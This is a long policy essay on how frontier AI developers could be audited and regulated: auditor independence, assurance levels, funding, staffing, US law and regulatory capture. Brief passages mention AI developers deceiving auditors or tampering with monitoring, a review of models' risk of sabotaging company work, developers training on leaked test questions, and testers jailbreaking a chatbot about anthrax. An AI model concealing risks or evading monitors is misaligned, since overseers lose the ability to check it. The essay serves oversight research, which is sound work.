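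According to 3ie (2019), which helped pay for the study, the regulator approved a similar system for the whole state in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

### Accountants, credit raters and breast implants

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mainly consulting, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen both sets of fees. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

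That year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors of public companies and can punish them. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers. Companies still pay for their own audits, and Congress did not require them to change audit firms regularly, as three former chairmen of the SEC had wanted.

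A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux suggests that inspections improve auditors' work. Some countries refused to admit American inspectors, so he could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who did not. The auditors who faced inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

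Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. In 2006 the agency Moody's gave its highest rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In 2010 Congress set up an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine the agencies every year. It also told the SEC to study whether a public board should assign raters to mortgage securities, which would have stopped banks from shopping for a good rating. The SEC did the study but never created the board.

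The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system and inspected the company regularly, but PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court later ruled that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test the implants. European rules now require notified bodies to inspect manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test their products, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body.

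### What an audit of an AI developer would cover

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say a thorough audit of an AI company should check whether its safety claims are true and judge its practices against the law, its own policies and the industry's best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain business if developers had to buy more assessments.

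Brundage and colleagues, like Ball and Ramakrishnan, look at the whole company instead of a single model. A company's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while its researchers use a more capable version with wider permissions. Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. They might find an undeclared training run in records of computing use, or learn from interviews that managers often overrule the safety team.

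They define four levels of assurance. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's ordinary interface, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
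| 2: moderate | Several months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Undeclared training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
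| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At levels 1 and 2, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. TÜV Rheinland made the same assumption about PIP. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so even a developer that followed their advice could hide a serious problem. Levels 3 and 4 are designed to catch deception, but the technology they require was not ready when the paper appeared.

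In December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary customers. Developers took part voluntarily, and evaluators usually tested a model once, although companies kept changing their models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues counted this review among the first audits to reach level 1.

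An AI evaluator also depends on developers for access. A developer can respond to a harsh report by refusing to let the evaluator examine its next model, even if the evaluator takes no money from the company. A law could remove this threat by giving auditors a right of access.

Auditors' financial dependence on their clients would be harder to deal with, because there are so few frontier developers. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's annual fees raises doubts about the auditor's independence. An auditor that worked only for the five largest AI developers, and charged them equal fees, would get 20 per cent of its income from each. It would need other kinds of work or another source of money.

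Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of funding, including insurers, customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They do not choose among these, but they would rule out payment by the audited company at level 3. Insurers pay for accidents, which gives them a good reason to want accurate audits, but their losses stop at the policy limit. A levy avoids this problem and could be very small. A charge of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have raised nearly $10 million, probably enough for a year's audit at level 3.

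### Which checks the government should do itself

Some checks may be too sensitive or important to leave to private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine systems of auditing, mainly American ones, in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. They drew from them a three-step test for deciding who should audit AI:

1. Decide how critical the check is. It is more critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if the auditor needs sensitive information, or if the company's claims are expensive to verify.
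2. Find out who has the staff, expertise and access to do it, or could build them.
3. Choose an auditor for each part of the work, which means designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

Stein and colleagues would involve a government body directly in some audits, such as testing whether a model could help design a virus once its safeguards are off. The results of that test would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a mistake could hurt millions of people who never used the model. A private firm could check a company's records, under public supervision, to see whether the company followed its own procedure for approving a release. Private firms could also run tests that need only ordinary access to a model.

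Their test is based on what governments do in other industries, and they did not measure whether those arrangements work. Brundage and colleagues would give private firms most of the work, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists. They also worry about concentrating power over AI in one institution. Government testers do not depend on developers' fees, but a government that wants to use a model for hacking may have other reasons to approve it. If private auditors did most checks and government testers checked the most dangerous abilities, developers at least could not choose who did the most important tests.

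### Certificates in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary certification. The government would authorise private bodies, each with its own standards and methods, and a developer could choose one to certify that it took more care than the law normally requires. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, for instance, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would probably not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer misused the models.

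Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI. Competing bodies could try different approaches. One might rely on expensive tests of each model, and another on monitoring how customers use it.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries and damaged property.

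The obvious objection is that certifiers would compete by being lenient. Protection from lawsuits could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer, which would want to get it as easily as possible. Gujarat's auditors faced the same pressure, and many reported what the plants wanted. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think such protection makes most sense for misuse that a developer could not have prevented even by following best practice.

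Reputation might limit certifiers' competition to please developers. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. A bank choosing a chatbot might likewise prefer one with a certificate from a strict examiner. But people who might be harmed and are not customers could not reward a careful certifier. A government could strengthen the incentive by cancelling developers' legal protection whenever it withdrew their certifier's authorisation. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers that might lose their authorisation.

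### Paying certifiers to be careful

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call a system of competing private regulators a "regulatory market". The government sets the results that companies must achieve, and the companies buy supervision from government-licensed private regulators. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han built a mathematical model of such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). Companies in the model can be safe or reckless, regulators can be thorough or lax, and both tend to copy whatever has been most profitable for others.

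Bova and colleagues found that having the government pay private regulators a bounty for each violation they find can easily fail, because companies learn to behave well under thorough regulators and badly under lax ones. Suppose a thorough check costs a regulator $2 million and the bounty is $5 million. If companies behave well whenever they face a thorough check, the thorough regulator finds no violations and loses $2 million. A lax regulator spends nothing, so other regulators copy it and the companies become reckless.

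Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed a violation they should have caught. With the same figures, the thorough regulator would receive $5 million and keep $3 million after its costs. The lax regulator, whose clients are reckless, would keep the whole $5 million unless the government discovered what it had missed. If the government discovered half of these cases, the lax regulator would earn $2.5 million on average, less than the thorough one. For thoroughness to pay better in this example, the government must discover more than 40 per cent of these cases, which it can do only by repeating some of the private regulators' work.

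The bonus in Gujarat worked in much the same way. It depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the back-checks, not on how many violations they found. An honest auditor could therefore earn the full amount at a clean plant, and auditors gained nothing by reporting pollution that wasn't there.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*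 (2026).

These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally, and update it every year. An independent third party must audit their compliance each year. The Act also has rules on what the auditor may see, what it must report, how long records must be kept and how the results are made public, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

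Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the Act shifts the requirement from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their procedures work. This improves on California's and New York's laws, which do not require audits. But the developer hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. A company could also make compliance easy by promising little in its framework, as under California's SB 53.

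The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second level of assurance would cost at least $1 million, so a first fine would cost a developer no more than the audit it skipped. The attorney general would easily notice a missing audit but would find it harder to detect one that consisted of only a few days of superficial work. Publishing the results might help if other experts could see which tests the auditor ran. The law may never be tested, because the FRONTIER Act would override it if Congress passed the bill before 2028.

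### Assigning auditors and repeating their work

The evidence best supports the system Gujarat adopted, in which someone other than the audited company assigns and pays the auditor, and someone else repeats part of the auditor's work. A regulator could keep a list of qualified AI auditors and randomly assign one to each developer, excluding any with a financial interest in that developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to understand a client, as they certainly would at an AI company. A three-year assignment would let an auditor learn the company's systems without having to please the company to keep the contract.

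Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in AI companies. A random choice of auditor might at first be between two or three organisations, but that would still be better than letting the developer choose the most lenient.

A second team could then repeat a random sample of the tests. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so the results might differ even if the auditor was honest. Each test would need enough runs to distinguish a false report from ordinary variation. Some checks should also be unannounced, since PIP passed its announced inspections while using the wrong silicone.

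There is less evidence for other common safeguards, such as limits on consulting, waiting periods before an auditor can join a client, and disclosure of financial ties. They are cheap and sensible, but governments have usually introduced them alongside other reforms, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Gujarat already certified auditors and limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but false reports were still common.

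Even accurate audits may change little unless the regulator acts on them. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they faced a real risk of closure, while plants slightly over the legal limit mostly carried on as before. An AI developer may also carry on as before if it expects only a letter after a bad audit.

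## Staff, money and legal power to enforce

A regulator that leaves testing to private auditors still needs staff to assign the auditors, repeat some of their work and act when an audit finds problems. A regulator that tests models itself needs many more staff. Most of the 2026 plans don't specify the agency's size, but it can be roughly estimated.

### What the work would take

Suppose five developers each release four major models a year. This pace is plausible, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. The agency checks each model for Amodei's four dangers and assigns four examiners to each. They spend about 30 days with the model and two more weeks preparing and writing up their findings. Every figure in the next two tables is an assumption.

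| Work | Assumption | Examiner-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 20 releases, 16 examiners for six weeks each | 1,920 |
| Smaller updates | 40 updates, two examiners for four weeks each | 320 |
| Follow-up | 20 examiner-weeks a year per major model, for retests and incidents | 400 |
| Total | | 2,640 |

If an examiner spends 40 weeks a year on this work, and the rest on holidays, training and writing new tests, the agency needs 66 examiners. But 66 people can staff only four full reviews at once, so if all five developers finished a model in the same month, one would have to wait.

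The cost depends heavily on what the agency pays its examiners.

| Yearly cost | At government pay | At AI-company pay |
|---|---|---|
| 66 examiners, at $300,000 or $1 million each including overheads | $20 million | $66 million |
| 66 lawyers, engineers, managers and security staff, at $250,000 each | $16.5 million | $16.5 million |
| Computing, at $1 million per full review and $100,000 per update | $24 million | $24 million |
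| Secure facilities | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | about $80 million | about $127 million |

Computing is the least certain cost. If it came to $5 million per full review, either total would rise by $80 million. Neither total includes examiners who follow each company all year, as bank supervisors do. Those examiners could cost up to another $100 million.

### What existing offices have

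The US testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It also has no permanent head. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

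Britain's technology department, DSIT, says in its 2025–26 accounts that the AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or roughly a dozen a year since it launched in late 2023. The institute has no duty to test every release and no power to stop one, so a budget of about $80 million does not look excessive for an agency with that duty and that power.

The figures for the older American regulators below are approximate and date from 2024, before the staff cuts of 2025.

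| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Can it keep a product off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Very few | $10 million | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About $80 million | No |
| AI Office (EU) | 36 enforcing the rules for general-purpose models | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes, through the Commission |
| FDA | 19,000 | $7 billion | Yes |
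| FAA's aviation safety staff | 7,500 | $1.7 billion | Yes |
| SEC | 5,000 | $2.1 billion | It can suspend trading in a security |

The older agencies are poor guides to the right size for an AI regulator. The FDA also inspects food factories and regulates tobacco, and the SEC oversees thousands of firms. But the table shows that CAISSI is far from able to run an approval system.

Congress has considered giving it more. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still provide the money in a separate law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody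 yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. On the estimate above, $100 million would fund a full programme of reviews if examiners accepted somewhat less than AI companies pay. Even at government pay rates, $20 million would cover about a quarter of the programme.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

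The main US federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year. A good AI engineer can cost a company five times as much, including shares. Congress has let some agencies pay more. Bank regulators and the SEC have their own, higher pay scales, and since 2016 the FDA has been able to pay some scientists as much as the president's salary of $400,000. An AI agency with the FDA's pay authority would still pay the best people well below the market rate, but the gap would be small enough for interesting work to make up some of the difference.

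Britain attracts staff by offering access to new AI models that few outside jobs can match. Its AI Security Institute tests leading systems before their public release. The institute advertised research posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000, but The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has still recruited people from OpenAI and Google. On the day a reporter visited, four of its experts were using an algorithm they had written to try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

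Secondments can fill some staffing gaps. A 1970 US law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations, though not from ordinary companies. A borrowed specialist in viruses could design a test in six months and then return to their employer. But an agency that borrowed most of its examiners would keep losing what they had learned about each developer. It would also have to stop them from examining any company they hoped to join later.

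### Taxes or fees

Congress can fund an agency from general taxation, but a later Congress can take the money back. In August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act gave the Internal Revenue Service about $79.4 billion to spend through 2031. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Congress rescinded $1.4 billion in 2023 and $20.2 billion in March 2024, blocked another $20.2 billion in September 2024, and rescinded about $11.7 billion in February 2026. About $25.9 billion remained, about a third of the original sum.

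An AI agency could suffer more from such cuts than a tax authority. The IRS brings in more money than it spends, which its defenders can cite in every budget negotiation, whereas an AI agency could point only to the absence of disasters. If it lost two-thirds of its 66 examiners, it could staff one full review at a time. If every model needed approval before release, developers would have to queue for reviews and would blame the agency for the delay.

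Industry fees are steadier. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, on condition that it hired more reviewers and met deadlines. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The same auditors found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1 to 3.5 per cent, a difference based on very few drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later as other drugs. The FDA disputed some of their data. Also in 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval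 had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

Together, these studies support using fees to hire reviewers but suggest caution about hard deadlines. An AI regulator could charge fees and keep the right to extend a review when its tests are inconclusive.

Congress must renew drug fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its performance goals with the companies that pay them, so the fees are not fully independent of politics or industry. An AI agency could reduce the companies' leverage with a permanent levy, set by a formula in the statute and unconnected to any single application. FINRA's members already pay for their own regulator. A levy of $127 million, split equally among five developers, would come to about $25 million each. Anthropic's share would be about 0.25 per cent of its computing bill for the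 third quarter of 2026.

### Keeping unreleased models safe

An agency that tests models before release must either hold copies of them or test them on the developer's computers. If it holds copies, a single break-in could expose the newest work of all five developers, possibly including versions without safeguards. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its company-filing system the year before and might have traded on what they found. The agency would need at least as much security as the developers, and in 2024 none of them had reached the third of RAND's five security levels.

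Testing on the developer's computers avoids making an extra copy of the model, but the developer could record the questions and train its next model to answer them. A sealed facility run by neither side's ordinary staff might protect both the model and the test, so the estimate includes $20 million a year for secure facilities. The facility would also have to contain the model, because a government test could go wrong as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face.

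### What Congress would have to write

Money and staff are of little use to a regulator if courts overturn its refusals to grant approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat an approval system for AI and concludes that Congress would have to create it by statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes a rule of great economic or political importance. No existing agency has such authority over what AI models can do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, can write standards but cannot penalise anyone for ignoring them.

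An executive order cannot fill the gap. Officially, a company that ignores Trump's June order risks only its reputation, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) observes.

The wording of the statute also matters more than it once did. Suppose Congress let an agency license "frontier models", and the agency decided that the term included an older model that a company had retrained. Until 2024, a court would have accepted the agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so a judge would now decide what "frontier model" means. The judge could find the agency's reasoning persuasive but would not have to defer to it. Congress can avoid some of these disputes by expressly letting the agency define the term within stated limits.

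Even with a good statute, the agency could be slow to make rules. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take another 90. Those steps alone can take seven or eight months, longer than OpenAI needed to get from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps. Courts have also allowed shortcuts for urgent dangers, such as for a 2003 aviation rule on revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk.

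### Are a model's answers speech?

A developer refused a licence would probably argue that the refusal violated its First Amendment right to free speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a chatbot's answers count as speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect text that a person produces with a model, as well as the algorithms that engineers write and discuss. They think courts are unlikely to protect a model's weights, because the weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to other people. They rely partly on a 1990s decision that does not bind other courts. In that case, about an encryption program called Snuffle, judges protected source code that people could read but did not extend this protection to the version a computer runs.

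If a court treated a release as speech, a licensing system could survive with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. Pre-market approval conflicts with the last safeguard because it puts the burden on the developer. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be easier to defend because they put the burden on the government.

Judges would also find it easier to uphold a test for the four dangers on Amodei's list than a general certificate of ethics. A rule against releasing a model that explains how to make a biological weapon restricts particular content, so a court might ask whether it was narrowly written to serve a compelling interest. National security has met that standard before, when the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. A rule like China's, which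 penalises answers that harm the country's image, would almost certainly fail.

### Who can fire the regulators

For most of the last century, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal, often by creating a commission with members from both parties whom the president could remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty. An AI commission of that kind would have been an obvious way to keep the White House from controlling licensing decisions.

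The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ruled out that design on 29 June. President Trump had fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his priorities. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he could, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials from being fired without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that making binding rules, judging cases and suing companies all count as executive power, which the president must control. An AI agency that issued licences and punished violators would exercise the same kind of power.

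On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

Congress can still write procedures that make an agency harder to control. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, and warns that either could slow or stop the agency. If an AI commission had five members and needed four to act, a president could paralyse it by dismissing two. Developers would then be unable to release any new model if the law required the commission's approval, but free to release dangerous ones if the law allowed release unless the commission objected.

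Separating the testing of models from the decision to block a release looks more promising. The Court noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, so a body that only tested models and published the results might be allowed to keep members protected from removal, although the ruling does not settle this. An official answerable to the president would make the decision. The president could still overrule the testers, but the public would know what they had found.

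Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. A legal duty to publish results, with dangerous details removed, would help protect the findings from interference while keeping any benefits of being close to the president.

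### Will AI make compliance cheap?

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier argue that the cost of complying with AI regulation will fall as AI improves. They generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but agree that AI agents will be able to do much of the compliance work. Agents could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run safety tests, watch for incidents and write reports. They could not physically guard a data centre, and automation would not shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer could publish a model's weights.

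One proposal is for some laws to take effect only once the necessary tools exist. An example is a ban on exporting the weights of models that would greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. The ban would start a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent. This would keep small firms from facing a rule they could not afford to follow.

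That condition would be hard to meet. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a test misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models, testers would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. Nobody has that many, and although testers could make variants of a few models, a test might catch every variant and still miss a new design. The Secretary would have to accept weaker evidence, or the ban might never begin.

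O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the larger risk, which is that AI models may develop dangerous abilities before the tools to detect them exist. Their trigger is therefore much better suited to duties such as annual reports, where a late start does limited harm, than to tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons.

Another proposal is that firms using an approved compliance tool face fewer inspections, or that regulators presume they have complied unless there is evidence to the contrary. A firm could abuse this by feeding the tool incomplete information, so the proposal would deny protection to any firm that did. The agency would still need to inspect some firms that use the tool to detect such abuse.

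Automation should help examiners as well. Software could compare a developer's test results with its raw logs, and O'Keefe and Frazier imagine government systems that answer a company's legal questions almost instantly without any official reading the company's secrets. But developers could also use AI to produce far longer filings, which examiners would then need AI to read. Examiners would have to check the AI's work, especially if the AI came from the company under review.

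The IRS's experience shows that an agency needs skilled people to benefit from automation. Its list of AI projects grew from 10 in 2022 to 126 in June 2025, with 77 of those still in development. GAO found that the IRS's research group had meanwhile lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, and that the IRS had no plan to replace their skills.

If AI halved the examiner-weeks in the earlier estimate, the agency would need 33 examiners instead of 66. Halving the support staff too would cut its yearly cost at AI-company pay from $127 million to about $85 million. The saving is only a third because computing and secure facilities would cost the same.

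## Regulatory capture and barriers to entry

Even an agency with enough examiners, money and legal power may use them to help the companies it regulates. Social scientists call this regulatory capture, but people debating AI use the term for four problems with different causes.

| Problem | How it happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that exclude rivals | Established companies support requirements that they can meet and newcomers cannot | Companies lobby for a costly rule that adds little safety, and fewer firms enter afterwards |
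| Weak enforcement | Officials go easy on possible future employers, or legislators weaken the agency to please donors | Examiners record violations, but few penalties follow |
| Dependence on the industry's information | Officials know only what companies tell them and come to see the risks as companies do | The agency adopts the companies' own tests and cannot repeat their results |
| Political control | The government of the day uses the agency to reward allies and punish critics | Similar companies get different treatment that test results cannot explain |

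Political control differs from capture in the usual sense, since it may harm the industry. But protecting an agency from one of these problems can expose it to the other. For example, a board that the president cannot dismiss is safer from White House control, but AI companies may gain more influence over it than anyone else if they fund it and supply its experts.

### Why an industry might want regulation

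The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit rather than to protect the public. Governments have a legal power to coerce that companies lack, and an industry can use that power to keep competitors out.

Stigler argued that American oil companies sought limits on imports instead of a cash subsidy because new refineries would have claimed a share of the cash. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though the companies would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. The agency that licensed American airlines had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling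 while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

An industry can also use regulation against substitutes for its product. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Voters tolerate such rules because each rule costs them too little to be worth studying, though it may be worth a great deal to the industry.

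The theory predicts that the largest AI developers will favour licences that few others can obtain and restrictions on downloadable models, which are the main substitute for their own. It also predicts that well-organised customers will resist such rules. Stigler found that states with many farm animals relative to their rural population started licensing vets later, which he took as a sign that farmers had opposed it. Banks and hospitals that buy AI might likewise oppose a rule that left them with only three suppliers.

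### What a claim of capture must prove

Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from who gained and who lost. But every rule benefits somebody, so an industry's gain is not enough to prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that anyone who calls an agency captured must say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it.

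In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal commission that regulated railways. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while doing very little, and to become friendlier to the railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but it records one man's prediction, not what the commission did.

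Another supposed case of regulatory capture dates from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the airwaves to broadcasting. Many writers blamed the influence of existing broadcasters. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report that historical research found no evidence of improper influence, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

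The standard may be too strict. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that, as Carpenter and Moss admit, probably no case meets it without controversy. It is a fair standard for accusing an existing agency of capture, but legislators designing a new agency can't wait for proof, so it makes sense for them to guard against capture that is merely likely.

Proof of capture would not always justify abolishing the agency. Suppose an AI regulator prevents $10 billion of harm a year, its rules cost the economy $4 billion, and the industry's influence destroys $3 billion of the benefit. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public still gains $3 billion a year. They would call it strong capture if the industry's influence destroyed more than $6 billion, because the public would then be better off without the regulator. They suspect, largely from case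 studies of American agencies, that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

### Lenient officials, borrowed expertise and political pressure

Moss and Carpenter think companies now try to weaken rules more often than they try to use them against competitors. Companies can weaken a rule by influencing the people who enforce it. For example, an examiner who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to offend that company.

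The evidence on such job moves is mixed, and officials can apparently impress future employers by being either lenient or tough. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that this leniency lowered the quality of the patents. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies against the agency had, on the whole, enforced the law more aggressively than other SEC lawyers.

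Officials may also favour an industry without meaning to. Moss and Carpenter describe a theoretical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which even a public-spirited regulator of a very complex industry depends on the companies' knowledge and makes decisions that suit them. The public may still do better under such a regulator than under a ban or no regulation. AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as encouraging capture: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources.

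Political pressure can affect enforcement separately from the industry's influence. In another study that Moss and Carpenter describe, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that changes in political leadership altered how strictly American officials enforced mine safety rules, even after allowing for the mining companies' influence. Londoño expects any agency that vets AI models to punish companies the government dislikes, and thinks the risk is especially high because AI can produce political speech. The unequal treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 may be an example, but outsiders cannot tell because the government has not published its review framework.

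### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

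| Form of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as arguing that regulation would help China win | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or supporting sympathetic academics | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

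Most of the experts feared that the industry's influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other thought that companies had no reason to protect a market before they had successfully commercialised their products, an argument that the industry's revenues have since made outdated. A former congressional staff member suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money to catch up.

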